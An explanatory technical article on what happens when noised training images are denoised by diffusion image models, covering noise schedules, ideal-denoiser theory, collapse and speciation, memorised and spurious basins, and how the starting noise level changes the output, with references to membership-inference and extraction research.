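# Denoising noised training images: what it reveals about memorisation in diffusion image models

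## What happens when a noised training image is denoised?

A diffusion model is a neural network that makes images by removing noise. Its developers add random noise to a large collection of pictures and train the network to identify the noise in each one. After training, the network can turn pure noise into a new picture by removing a little noise at a time. Stable Diffusion, an openly released text-to-image model, works this way, as do Google's Imagen and OpenAI's DALL-E 2.

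In the noise-and-denoise test, someone adds noise to a training image until the noise hides part or most of it, then runs the network from there instead of from pure noise. The result may be the same picture, a variant of it (such as the same pose with a different face), or something unrelated. Some of the literature calls this a forward-backward experiment or a U-turn, and *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (Sharma and Martiniani, 2026) uses both terms.

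A network may recover a training image from a noised copy without having memorised it, because the copy still contains some of the image. A network that had never seen the image might do just as well. Interpreting any such result therefore first requires knowing how much of the image remained after the noise was added.

### Adding the noise

The standard recipe comes from Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*. Write $x_0$ for the clean image, as a list of pixel values scaled to lie between −1 and 1, and $\epsilon$ for an equally long list of random numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The noisy image at timestep $t$ is then

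$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon .$$

The timestep $t$ is a position on the noise scale, from 0 (the clean image) to $T$ (almost pure noise), where $T$ is usually 1,000. The squares of the two coefficients add up to 1, so the noise grows as the image fades. Developers normally fix the noise schedule, a list of small numbers $\beta_1, \dots, \beta_T$, before training. Each $\alpha_t$ is $1-\beta_t$, and $\bar\alpha_t$ is the product of all the $\alpha$'s up to $t$. The formula computes the noised image at any timestep directly from the clean image, without computing the steps between.

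In the linear schedule of Ho and colleagues, $\beta$ rises in equal steps from 0.0001 to 0.02. The schedule is still in use. *Physical-State-Guided Diffusion Sampling for Full-Waveform Inversion* (2026), a paper on seismic imaging, sets it out and also gives a continuous version, $\bar\alpha = \exp(-0.1s - 9.95s^2)$ with $s = t/T$, which makes it easy to check values by hand. At $s = 0.5$, $\bar\alpha$ is 0.079 and the image's coefficient, $\sqrt{\bar\alpha}$, is 0.28.

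The table gives that coefficient for the linear schedule and for two others in common use, all with $T$ = 1,000.

| Timestep t | Linear: image | Linear: noise | Cosine: image | Stable Diffusion: image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.32 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| 250 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.82 |
| 500 | 0.28 | 0.96 | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| 750 | 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.24 |
| 1,000 | 0.006 | 1.00 | 0.00005 | 0.07 |

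On the linear schedule, the image and the noise carry equal weight at about $t$ = 260, and by $t$ = 500 the noise is more than three times as strong. The noisiest steps are nearly wasted. *Improved Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2021) reports that, on small images, skipping up to 20% of the reverse process did little harm to a model trained with this schedule, and it proposes the cosine schedule as a remedy. *Generative Models* (2026) similarly criticises the linear schedule for removing signal faster than necessary. The amount of noise at a given $t$ therefore depends on the schedule. At $t$ = 500, the image coefficient is 0.28 under the linear schedule and 0.70 under the cosine schedule, so two papers that both start halfway may have given their models very different inputs.

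Some of the image can also be recovered even when its coefficient is small. At $t$ = 750 on the linear schedule, the image is scaled by 0.06 and the noise by nearly 1, so a single pixel reveals almost nothing. But averaging a patch of 100 by 100 pixels reduces the noise by a factor of 100 and preserves the brightness the pixels share, so a clearly light or dark patch is still detectable. Coarse layout and colour therefore survive much more noise than texture and fine detail do.

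Even at the last timestep, some of the training image remains. *Common Diffusion Noise Schedules and Sample Steps are Flawed* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2023) calculates that Stable Diffusion's schedule leaves 0.068 of the image at $t$ = 1,000, against 0.006 for the linear schedule. The remnant holds mainly the lowest frequencies, such as the average level of each colour channel, and the model learns in training to rely on it. Pure noise always has an average of about zero, so when generation starts from it, the model tends towards medium brightness, which is why it struggled with prompts such as "Solid black color". In Stable Diffusion, an image noised all the way to $t$ = 1,000 therefore differs slightly from fresh noise, and its overall tone may carry over into the result. Sharma and Martiniani describe full noising as erasing the previous image, so that the reverse process becomes a fresh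 draw, which is approximately true of the picture's content.

### Taking the noise away

Training repeats one small exercise many times. The training program picks an image at random, picks a timestep uniformly between 1 and $T$, draws noise, and mixes the two by the formula above. The network, written $\epsilon_\theta$, receives the noisy image and the timestep and outputs a guess at the noise. The program then adjusts the network's weights to reduce the squared error

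$$\left\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta\!\left(\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon,\; t\right)\right\rVert^2 .$$

The first half of the noise-and-denoise test, adding noise to a training image, is the same operation used in training. The result is the kind of input the network was trained on, differing only in the noise sample.

To generate an image, Ho and colleagues begin with pure noise $x_T$ and apply the following update for $t = T, T-1, \dots, 1$:

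$$x_{t-1} = \frac{x_t - c_t\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)}{\sqrt{1-\beta_t}} + \sigma_t z, \qquad c_t = \frac{\beta_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}} .$$

Each step subtracts a small fraction of the predicted noise, rescales the result, and adds fresh noise $z$ of size $\sigma_t$ (none at the final step). Because of the fresh noise, two runs from the same $x_t$ can produce different images. The large features of an image settle before its details.

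There is also a shortcut. Solving the noising formula for $x_0$, with the network's guess in place of the true noise, gives a clean image in a single evaluation, the one-step estimate:

$$\hat{x}_0 = \frac{x_t}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}} - r_t\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t), \qquad r_t = \sqrt{\frac{1-\bar\alpha_t}{\bar\alpha_t}} .$$

The one-step estimate takes little compute, and several of the membership tests discussed later rely on a similar estimate. But it doesn't reliably show what step-by-step denoising will produce. The factor $r_t$ magnifies any error in the predicted noise, about 3.4 times at $t$ = 500 on the linear schedule and about 157 times at $t$ = 1,000. Training on squared error also pushes the network towards the average of all the images that fit the input. Lin and colleagues note that an ideal model without text input, given no signal, would predict the mean of the whole dataset.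 The one-step estimate from heavy noise therefore tends to be blurry, while step-by-step denoising gradually produces one specific image.

### Where a run starts and where it stops

"Partial denoising" can mean starting the reverse process partway through or stopping it early. In the first case, the process starts from an image noised to, say, $t$ = 500 and runs to $t$ = 0, producing a clean image. In the second, it starts at $t = T$ and stops at, for example, $t$ = 300, leaving a noisy image. A run can also do both, or take a one-step estimate at the stopping point. The starting point matters more for studying memorisation because it determines whether the input contains any of the training image, and the input to a run from $t = T$ contains none of it, even if the run stops early.

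Ho and colleagues did a partial run in 2020, noising celebrity portraits to $t$ = 500 and then running the reverse process to the end. This produced high-quality likenesses of the originals, while starting from $t$ = 1,000 produced new faces. They also denoised the same noisy image several times. The results differed only in fine detail when the image had little noise, and shared only large-scale features when it had a lot. Neither experiment was about memorisation; the portraits were part of a demonstration of blending two faces, and Ho and colleagues treated the good likenesses as a sign that the model worked.

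Partial runs became common through image editing. In *SDEdit* (2021), Meng, He and colleagues took a guide made of rough coloured strokes painted by a user, added enough noise to hide the crude edges but keep the layout, and ran the model from that intermediate point to get a realistic picture. Adding more noise made the picture more realistic but less faithful to the guide. On their scale from 0 to 1, starting points between 0.3 and 0.6 worked well for reasonable guides. On the linear schedule above, that range would correspond to image coefficients from about 0.63 down to 0.16.

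Meng and colleagues also proved a bound that bears directly on the test. They work with a version of the process that leaves the image at full strength and adds noise of growing size $\sigma(t_0)$, where $t_0$ is the starting point. Suppose the squared length of the model's score (its estimate of the direction in which images become more probable) never exceeds a constant $C$. Then, for an image of $d$ values, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

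$$\lVert x_{\text{in}} - x_{\text{out}}\rVert^2 \le \sigma^2(t_0)\left(C\sigma^2(t_0) + d + 2\sqrt{-d\log\delta} - 2\log\delta\right).$$

The right-hand side shrinks to zero with the noise and does not depend on the training set. Any model that meets the condition must therefore return something close to its input when the noise is low enough, whether or not it was trained on the image.

Users of image-to-image software choose the starting timestep through a setting called "strength". In Hugging Face's *Image-to-image* guide to Diffusers, a widely used software library, a strength of 0.8 with 50 inference steps means adding 40 steps' worth of noise and then denoising for 40 steps. Hugging Face's reference page for the Stable Diffusion version lists 0.8 as the default and credits the mechanism to SDEdit. With Stable Diffusion's schedule, a strength of 0.8 corresponds to roughly $t$ = 800,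 where the image's coefficient is still about 0.19. At a strength of 1, according to the same page, the tool "essentially ignores" the image, although the remnant that Lin and colleagues measured is still present.

### Compressed images and captions

Stable Diffusion adds noise to a compressed version of the image rather than to its pixels. It is a latent diffusion model, a design from *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021). An encoder compresses the image into a smaller array of numbers, called the latent. Noising and denoising both happen in the latent, and a decoder turns the result back into pixels. The formulas stay the same, with the latent in place of $x_0$. Because the compression loses a little information, even a run that recovered the latent perfectly would not return the original pixel for pixel.

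The model also takes a text prompt, which a text encoder turns into a set of vectors. Cross-attention layers feed these vectors into the network at every denoising step, letting each part of the image draw on the relevant words. Most tools then amplify the prompt's influence with classifier-free guidance, which compares the predictions made with and without the prompt and moves further in the direction of the difference. In a noise-and-denoise test, the caption is therefore a second source of information about the image. A run with the training caption is a different experiment from a run with an empty prompt, even if both start from the same noisy latent.

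### Measuring whether the same image came back

"The same picture" needs a definition, and two measures do most of the work in this literature. One is the normalised pixel distance. For images $a$ and $b$ with $d$ values each, scaled to lie between 0 and 1,

$$\ell_2(a,b) = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i (a_i-b_i)^2 / d},$$

which gives 0 for identical images and at most 1. Carlini, Hayes, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, use it and supply two useful reference points. A portrait that Stable Diffusion reproduced almost exactly lies 0.031 from the training image, a typical error of about 8 levels on the usual 255-level scale. A generated photograph of Barack Obama, entirely recognisable but new, lies more than 0.3 from every image in the training set.

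Pixel distance is strict about position and lax about content. A mirrored copy can score as far away, while two unrelated pictures with large grey backgrounds can score as close. (Carlini and colleagues ran into the grey backgrounds when comparing generated images with one another, and got round them by cutting each image into 16 tiles and counting only the worst-matching pair.)

The other measure, SSCD, compares learned features. Pizzi, Roy and colleagues introduced it in *A Self-Supervised Descriptor for Image Copy Detection* (2022). They built it at Meta for content moderation, to recognise known pictures after users have cropped them, recompressed them or added an emoji. They trained a network to give altered versions of one image similar descriptors (short lists of numbers) and different images dissimilar ones. The score is the cosine similarity of two descriptors, which is near 1 for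 copies. The paper counts two images as copies only if both derive from the same two-dimensional source, so two photographs of one building do not qualify.

There is no agreed cut-off. *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?* (2022) and *Understanding and Mitigating Copying in Diffusion Models* (2023) both look for copying among pairs that score above 0.5, though the latter warns that simple textures can score highly without any copying. *MONET* (2026), which presents an image dataset, removed near-duplicates above 0.75 and still found false positives. Images that shared a template but had different data and titles scored 0.91 and 0.92. Pizzi and colleagues also trained SSCD on heavily blurred copies, which they suggest makes it less sensitive to fine detail. This suits moderation, but in a noise-and-denoise test it probably means that a variant with the right layout and the wrong details can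 score too high, so it is worth also checking the pixel distance and the images themselves.

### What the attacker already has

Privacy researchers distinguish three attacks on a trained model, which Carlini and colleagues rank from strongest to weakest as extraction, reconstruction and membership inference. The attacks differ in how much of the image the attacker starts with. In extraction, the attacker does not have the image, though they may know other things, such as its caption. The formal definition requires an efficient algorithm that "does not receive x as input" and still outputs something within a set distance of $x$. In reconstruction, the attacker has part of the image and wants to recover the rest. In membership inference, the attacker has the whole image and wants to know only whether it was in the training set.

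Anyone who runs the noise-and-denoise test on a training image already has that image, so even an exact copy in the output does not count as extraction. The test can provide evidence about the model, which makes it closest to membership inference. Extraction and membership inference are easy to confuse here because one well-known paper includes both. Carlini and colleagues used pure noise and known captions in their extraction attack on Stable Diffusion, and used noised training images only in membership tests on small models trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32-by-32-pixel pictures.

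Attacks also differ in the access they need. In the same paper's terms, a black-box attacker can send prompts and collect finished images but cannot control the random noise inside the system. A white-box attacker has the model itself and can therefore make it denoise any input, which the test requires. Later papers describe levels of access between these two. *Responsible Diffusion* (Wei, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attacks and defences, adds a grey-box attacker who sees the intermediate outputs of each denoising step but not the weights. Sharma and Martiniani describe "sampler-level control", the ability to noise a sample to a chosen timestep and denoise it back without needing gradients or inspecting the weights.

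Anyone who downloads an openly released model such as Stable Diffusion has white-box access to it. A closed service that accepts only text prompts doesn't allow the denoising test, but one that accepts an uploaded image and a strength setting allows a rough version of it.

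## Why would a model give back the training image?

The training exercise described above has an exact best answer, and a network that learned it perfectly could produce only its training images. Real networks approximate that answer, and how closely they do so helps determine whether denoising a noised training image gives back the same image, a variant of it or something else.

### The ideal denoiser

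Suppose the training set holds $N$ images, $x_1$ to $x_N$, and the training program picks each equally often. A noisy input $x_t$ could have come from any of them. If it came from $x_i$, the noise must have been the difference between $x_t$ and the scaled-down image $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_i$, and larger differences are less probable. Bayes' rule gives the probability that $x_i$ was the source:

$$w_i(x_t) = \frac{\exp\!\left(-\lVert x_t-\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_i\rVert^2 / 2(1-\bar\alpha_t)\right)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp\!\left(-\lVert x_t-\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_j\rVert^2 / 2(1-\bar\alpha_t)\right)} .$$

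Because training uses squared error, the ideal clean prediction is the average of the training images under these weights:

$$\hat{x}_0 = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i(x_t)\,x_i .$$

Under heavy noise the weights are almost equal, which produces the blurry average mentioned earlier. Under light noise one weight is close to 1, and the prediction is a single training image. A step-by-step run goes from heavy noise to light noise, so it ends on a training image wherever it started. In *An exact information theory of generalization phase transitions in Bayesian diffusion models*, Hunt, Kamb and Ganguli (2026) compare the calculation to guessing which training image lies behind the noise, a game that becomes too easy as the noise falls.

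This sets diffusion models apart from models such as image classifiers, which can fit their training examples perfectly and still do well on new ones. Marion and Wu (2026) point out in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* that these two goals conflict in a diffusion model, because at the minimum of the training loss it generates near-exact copies of its training images.

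*Memorization and Malign Generalization in Conditional Diffusion Models with Random Features* (2026) considers training sets in which each image has its own condition, such as a unique caption. Given that caption, only one image has any weight, so the ideal denoiser returns that image at every noise level, even from pure noise.

### How much noise the ideal denoiser can undo

Take 50,000 images the size of CIFAR-10 pictures, each a list of 3,072 numbers between −1 and 1, and suppose that two of them typically differ by 0.5 in each number. The squared distance between them, $D^2$, is then 3,072 × 0.25 = 768. Now add noise to one image and compare its weight with the weight of a single rival. Putting the noising formula into the weights shows that the logarithm of their ratio averages

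$$m = \frac{\bar\alpha_t\,D^2}{2(1-\bar\alpha_t)}$$

and varies around that average from one noise sample to the next, with variance $2m$. At $t$ = 500 on the linear schedule, $\bar\alpha_t$ is 0.079 and $m$ is about 33, so the true image typically outweighs the rival by more than a hundred trillion to one. At $t$ = 750, $\bar\alpha_t$ is 0.0034 and $m$ is about 1.3, which is less than four to one.

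But with 49,999 rivals, a few will fit the noisy input well by chance. If the images are scattered like independent random points, half of the variance comes from the overlap between the noise and the true image, which affects every rival equally. Each rival also has its own random part, with variance $m$. The largest of $N$ normal draws is about $\sqrt{2\ln N}$ standard deviations above the mean, so the best-fitting rival closes about $\sqrt{2m\ln N}$ of the gap. It closes the whole gap when $m = 2\ln N$.

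For 50,000 images, $2\ln N$ is 21.6, and $m$ falls to that value near $t$ = 540, where $\bar\alpha_t$ is 0.053. Up to that timestep, the ideal denoiser can usually pick the right image out of the 50,000, even though the noise is by then over four times as strong as the image. The crossing is gradual in a set this small, because random variation in the noise moves it by about 40 timesteps either way.

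A more exact condition for the crossing, equivalent to a formula that Biroli, Bonnaire and colleagues (2024) derive in *Dynamical Regimes of Diffusion Models*, is

$$\ln N = \frac{d}{2}\,\ln\!\left(1+\frac{\sigma^2\,\bar\alpha_t}{1-\bar\alpha_t}\right),$$

where $d$ is the number of values per image and $\sigma^2$ their variance, here 0.125. It puts the crossing at $t$ = 537. It also shows how little extra data helps. Doubling the training set lowers the crossing by about five timesteps. Lowering it to $t$ = 100 would take a training set whose size is a number with almost 500 digits. Biroli and colleagues call this a curse of dimensionality, since the number of images needed grows exponentially with the number of values in each.

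Real images cross at less noise than independent random points would, because they resemble one another. A rival at a tenth of the typical squared distance has an $m$ of only 3.3 at $t$ = 500, where the typical rival has 33. More generally, Hunt and colleagues prove that, for large training sets and high-dimensional inputs, the ideal denoiser memorises when the noisy input carries more than $\ln N$ of mutual information (the average reduction in uncertainty) about the image behind it. Photographs vary mostly in a few broad patterns, such as overall brightness and the placing of light and dark areas, and measuring these more precisely adds less information than measuring thousands of independent patterns. If all the variation in the example lay in ten directions instead of 3,072, the same calculation would put the crossing near $t$ = 420. They also prove that, for any data, correlations between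 pixels can only lower the information available at a given noise level, which supports the direction of this effect.

All of this applies when the noised image belongs to the training set. The ideal denoiser cannot restore an image from outside the set, because it has only training images to average. Hunt and colleagues tested a close variant of the ideal denoiser, in which each output pixel depends on a square patch of the noisy image. With patches 15 pixels wide, and noise as strong as the image, it restored a training image perfectly and a test image poorly.

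### Collapse and speciation

Biroli and colleagues call the crossing the collapse time. Below this noise level, the ideal denoiser heads towards one training image. They also explain the crossing geometrically, without assuming that the points are independent and random. Noising one training image many times produces a cloud of points around it. At low noise the clouds are separate, so a point inside one clearly belongs to that cloud's image. The clouds grow with the noise until together they fill the whole region that noised images of this kind occupy, including noised versions of images outside the training set. Above that noise level, a noisy image can no longer be matched to the training image it came from.

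The speciation time lies at a higher noise level, below which the broad class of the final image no longer changes. It depends on $\Lambda$, the variance of the data along its principal component, which is the pattern along which the images vary most. Speciation happens at about the point where $\Lambda\bar\alpha_t = 1$, because more noise than that hides the difference between the classes. A set of pandas and seashores, one of the pairs tested, has a large $\Lambda$ if the two kinds of picture differ strongly in layout and tone.

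The theory predicts that, with an ideal denoiser, the noise-and-denoise test always returns a training image. Starting below the collapse time returns the original. Starting between the collapse and speciation times returns an image of the same class, though not necessarily the original. Starting above the speciation time may return an image of either class.

To test the theory on real pictures, Biroli and colleagues paused the reverse process partway, made two copies of the half-denoised image and finished each with different random noise. They then recorded how often both copies ended in the same class, or on the same training image. These rates changed about where the theory predicted. But to see collapse, they had to keep the training sets small, at 2,000 images for two versions of ImageNet and 200 for LSUN, a collection of scene photographs. With more images, their network could not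 reproduce the sharp behaviour of the ideal denoiser at low noise.

*Not Every Time and Frequency Need to Be Forgotten in Diffusion Unlearning* (Park and Park, 2025) collects estimates that put collapse at roughly $t$ = 100 to 260 and speciation at 500 to 800. But *U-Turn Diffusion* (Behjoo and Chertkov, 2024) found that both times vary considerably from image to image.

### Why trained networks depart from the ideal

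Limited capacity is the simplest explanation for why a network doesn't compute the ideal prediction, but it cannot be the whole explanation. The network would have to hold every training image in its weights, and large training sets do not fit. Marion and Wu trained networks of 3 million to 201 million parameters on parts of CIFAR-10 and found that the larger ones began to memorise sooner but also produced better new images before that point. They argue that standard networks have room to memorise their training data, and that training normally stops long before they memorise it.

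A second reason is that networks tend to learn smoother functions than the ideal one, which at low noise jumps from one training image to another as the input crosses the boundary between them. According to *Smoothing the Score Function to Enhance Generalization in Diffusion Models* (2026), runs collapse onto training points under the ideal function, while a learned function interpolates between them. The training procedure contributes to this smoothness. Marion and Wu describe earlier theory showing that a large learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) keeps a network from settling into sharp minima of the loss, which typically include the memorising solution.

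The design of the network also affects whether it gives back a training image. *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2024) studies two restrictions in convolutional networks. One is locality, where each output pixel depends only on a neighbourhood of the input. The other is equivariance, where the network applies the same rule at every position. A denoiser with both restrictions can still match each patch to the training images, but neighbouring patches may match different images. The output is then a mosaic of training patches, and the number of possible mosaics is enormous. After Kamb and Ganguli fitted a single setting that changes with the noise level, their formula predicted individual outputs of trained convolutional networks with a median $r^2$ of 0.94 to 0.96 on four datasets, where 1 would be perfect.

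In the worked example, locality lowers the crossing from $t$ = 537 to about 174 if each pixel depends on a patch of 5 by 5 pixels, or 75 numbers instead of 3,072. Above that noise level, a patch is compatible with many training images, so the denoiser has to blend them.

### What happens as the training set grows

Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023) ran perhaps the clearest experiment on this change, in *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*. They shrank face photographs from the CelebA collection to 80 by 80 pixels, removed duplicates and drew two subsets with no image in common. They trained one network on each subset, then used both to generate images from the same noise, and repeated this with subsets of 1 to 100,000 images.

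With up to 100 images per subset, each network produced near-copies of images in its own training set, so the two outputs were unrelated. At 1,000 images, the outputs resembled a training image but were distorted in places. At 100,000, the two networks produced nearly the same face, which did not resemble the images in either training set. Neither network could have copied it, so both must have learned it from what the subsets had in common.

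A rough comparison of parameters and pixels fits the pattern. The network had 7.6 million parameters, while 100 such pictures contain 640,000 pixels, 1,000 contain 6.4 million, and 100,000 contain 640 million. Parameters do not store pixels one for one, so the close match at 1,000 pictures may be a coincidence, but the largest set was far too big for the network to store.

The measurements of denoising error matter even more for the noise-and-denoise test than the matching faces do. Networks trained on 1 or 10 images removed noise very well from those images and badly from others. As the training set grew, performance generally fell on the training images and rose on comparable new ones, until at 100,000 training images the two were essentially the same at every noise level.

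To find what the two networks had in common, Kadkhodaie and colleagues examined how one of these denoisers responds to small changes in its input. They found that it breaks the picture into wave-like patterns that follow that image's contours and smooth areas, then keeps the strong patterns and shrinks the weak ones. This suits photographs, in which a few such patterns carry most of the content. When they scrambled the pixels of every face in the same way, which destroys contours but loses no information, the networks did substantially worse. The explanation may be specific to convolutional networks. *On the Anisotropy of Score-Based Generative Models* (2025) found further evidence for it in those networks, but did not find the wave-like patterns in transformers, the design behind many newer image models.

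The networks agree partly because two large subsets of the same collection have almost the same mean and correlations between pixels. *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models* (Wang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan, 2026) shows that these statistics already predict much of what each network generates from a given noise sample. So two networks can agree on a picture's general appearance without having learned much about faces.

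Hunt and colleagues combine locality and training-set size in one theory. For each noise level, they calculate a critical patch size, above which a patch carries more than $\ln N$ of information and the denoiser memorises. Patches far smaller than this give poor results because they miss useful correlations, so the best size is close to the critical size, and it shrinks as the noise falls. Denoisers built this way predicted the individual outputs of both convolutional networks and transformers, with $r^2$ peaking at around 0.9 after 10 to 30 passes through the training data, then slowly declining. The theory therefore describes early training best, and memorisation comes later.

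### Memorised images as basins of attraction

A network rarely memorises its whole training set or generalises from all of it; it may memorise some images and treat the rest as examples of a pattern. Researchers have described this mixed state using the theory of associative memory. An associative memory, such as the Hopfield network of 1982, stores patterns as low points in an energy landscape. Given a damaged copy of a pattern, the system moves downhill until it reaches the stored original. A low point's basin of attraction is the region from which the system reaches that point. *In search of dispersed memories* (2023) showed that, near the end of the reverse process, a large class of diffusion models has the same energy landscape as modern associative memories.

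Pham, Raya and colleagues (2025) develop the idea in *Memorization to Generalization*. The ideal denoiser corresponds to an energy in which the training images are the stored patterns and the noise level is the temperature, and denoising amounts to moving downhill in that energy. When an associative memory stores too many patterns, its energy gains new low points that match none of them, which physicists call spurious states. Pham and colleagues predicted that diffusion models would have them too.

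The first experiment used small models trained on points from a circle. With two training points, the model had a basin around each. With nine, low points appeared where there was no training point. With 1,000, the low points had merged into a continuous ring, and the model could generate any position on the circle.

The image experiments used four standard datasets and trained models on 38 training-set sizes for each, from two images up to the full set. Each model generated four times as many images as it had trained on. A generated image counted as memorised if it closely matched a training image, as spurious if it matched another generated image but no training image, and as generalised if it matched neither. As the training sets grew, the memorised share fell, the generalised share rose, and the spurious share peaked in between. One spurious image was an aeroplane with a large wing that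 no plane in the training set had. Another was a shirt with one sleeve, from a model whose training shirts had two sleeves or none.

They measured basin size with a version of the noise-and-denoise test, adding noise to a generated image and finding the highest noise level from which the reverse process still recovered it, within a margin of error. The basin's radius was the distance between the clean image and that noisy version. On average, memorised images had the largest basins, followed by spurious images, while generalised images had much smaller ones. Pham (2026), in the dissertation *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models*, adds that the basins of memorised images shrink as the training set grows, until they are about the size of spurious ones. Wider networks memorise more images before this change begins.

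Spurious basins complicate the test. An image that the model recovers after heavy noise lies in a large basin, but the model may have invented the image at the bottom of that basin rather than memorised it. Only a comparison with the training set can distinguish these cases. A noised training image could also end up in a neighbouring spurious basin, so that the model produces the same wrong variant each time. This would look like a memorised image with a few details changed.

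There is less evidence from large models, because nobody can search their training and generated sets as thoroughly. Pham and colleagues measured how sharply the landscape curves around a few hand-picked images from Stable Diffusion. The most sharply curved case was an exact duplicate of its training image. Intermediate cases kept the scene but changed details such as the colour of the curtains or the pattern of a rug, and the flattest case varied most. This matches the results from smaller models, but so few hand-picked examples cannot show how common each kind is. Sharma and Martiniani found a related mixture in Stable Diffusion 1.4, where the layout of a furnished room came back from almost complete noise but the pictures on its walls changed from run to run.

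## How does the starting noise level change what comes back?

A trained network can produce new pictures, which the ideal denoiser cannot, so its output changes in more stages as the starting timestep rises. At low noise, a single pass returns the same image. With more noise, it returns the same scene with altered details, such as a leopard with different eyes. With still more, it returns another image of the same class, and finally an image of another class. The noise levels at which these changes happen depend on the picture, the model and how the experimenter decides that two pictures match.

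### The U-turn experiments

Behjoo and Chertkov ran the noise-and-denoise test at many noise levels because they wanted to shorten image generation. If a model can start from a moderately noised photograph and still produce something new, it can skip the noisiest steps. They looked for the lowest noise level at which the output stops resembling the input, and called it the memorization time. They used existing models from Tero Karras and colleagues without retraining them, mostly with a sampler that adds fresh noise as it denoises.

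The first model generates ImageNet photographs at 64 by 64 pixels and takes a class label, which was set to the original image's class. Its noise scale had 255 steps. Outputs reproduced the original from starting levels up to somewhere between steps 150 and 200. Above that, they were new images of the same class, because the label fixed the class. For a given image and random seed, the change was fairly abrupt, with clear pictures on both sides instead of blends, and each starting level above it gave a different picture.

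The second model generates CIFAR-10 images without a label, on a scale of 512 noise steps. Outputs diverged from the original at starting steps between 150 and 250 and changed class between 250 and 400. Some images changed class early but returned to the original class from a higher starting level. Behjoo and Chertkov attribute this to chance, since a heavily noised image can still land in the region that leads to its old class. Between the two transitions, some outputs were unclear or looked like mixtures, and quality recovered at higher noise. Behjoo and Chertkov suggest that an image may go through several class changes instead of one.

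To avoid relying only on their eyes, they also measured an autocorrelation. Write $x^{(n)}$ for the $n$-th original and $y^{(n)}$ for what the model returns, both as lists of pixel values. The measure is

$$C = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{x^{(n)}\cdot y^{(n)}}{x^{(n)}\cdot x^{(n)}} ,$$

which is 1 when every output equals its original and falls as they diverge. They computed it over 1,000 samples for each of four ImageNet classes: hens, oranges, palaces and restaurants. It declined steadily with noise, then levelled off at a value that differed a good deal between classes. Two unrelated photographs of oranges still have a lot of orange in common, so their pixel values partly agree. Behjoo and Chertkov allowed for this by placing the memorization time where $C$ falls to 1.2 times its value at the last step. That gave roughly step 200, though they chose the factor of 1.2 partly by looking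 at the pictures.

The class averages hide large differences between images. On CIFAR-10, two aeroplanes had noticeably different curves, and neither matched the average over 1,000 aeroplanes. Two trucks differed in the same way. Both transition times also varied between noise samples. An average transition time is therefore a poor standard for judging whether a particular image has come back from an unusual amount of noise.

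A smooth decline in the overall average similarity also doesn't show memorisation, because a denoiser with no memory of any image would produce one too. The autocorrelation curve averaged over 5,000 CIFAR-10 images of all classes came close to one that Behjoo and Chertkov calculated for Gaussian data, using only the covariance of the pixels and no individual image. They also replaced the noisiest part of the reverse process with the Gaussian calculation. Image quality matched the ordinary model's if the network took over at about the noise level where the class changes, and got worse if it took over later.

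### When a good quality score means copying

Researchers usually judge a diffusion model by its FID, or Fréchet Inception Distance. They pass a set of real images and a set of generated ones through an image-recognition network, then compare the mean and covariance of the features it computes. A lower score is better. Because the score describes whole sets, it does not measure whether any output copies a particular real image.

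The noise-and-denoise test starts from real images. Behjoo and Chertkov warn that at low noise, the outputs get a low FID only because they are near-copies of the input photographs, and so look real. This matters little in ordinary generation, which doesn't start from real images.

A second batch of runs avoided this problem by starting at the same noise level but from artificial inputs containing no real photograph. At low noise these runs scored extremely badly, because the inputs were unlike any noised picture. On ImageNet the two batches reached similar scores at about step 200, so from there on, having a real image in the input no longer improved the quality of the outputs much.

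### Converting the step numbers

The steps in these models are unequal, small near the clean image and large near pure noise. The models leave the image at full strength and add noise whose size, $\sigma$, grows to 80. For both reasons, you can't convert step 150 of 512 to $t$ = 293 out of 1,000 by simple proportion.

Behjoo and Chertkov's steps can be roughly converted to $t$ on the linear schedule if they kept the default spacing of Karras and colleagues, in which the seventh root of $\sigma$ rises in equal increments as $\sigma$ goes from 0.002 to 80. With that spacing, $\sigma$ is about 0.3 at step 150 of 512, 2.3 at step 250 and 22 at step 400. Dividing the noisy image by $\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}$ puts it in the form that Ho and colleagues use, with an image coefficient of $1/\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}$. The three steps then correspond to about $t$ = 90, 420 and 780, and the ImageNet range, steps 150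 to 200 of 255, to about $t$ = 580 to 780.

### Why the class changes suddenly and the details do not

Sclocchi, Favero and Wyart (2024), in *A Phase Transition in Diffusion Models Reveals the Hierarchical Nature of Data*, measured the class change on a larger scale. They used an ImageNet diffusion model at 256 by 256 pixels with 1,000 timesteps and no class label. They noised 10,000 images, ten from each class, to a range of timesteps and denoised them. Then they ran each original and its output through an image classifier and compared the classifier's responses at each layer. The early layers of a classifier respond to local features such as edges and textures, and the last layer gives a score for each class.

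The class scores of the original and the output stayed similar at low noise, then diverged sharply near $t$ = 500. Similarity in the classifier's early layers declined gradually across the whole noise range. Past $t$ = 500, the two images were most similar in these early layers, so the output had a new subject made partly from pieces of the old one. In one example, a dog became a jaguar with the dog's paws and ears. In another, a car became a sofa whose armrests followed the shape of the headlights.

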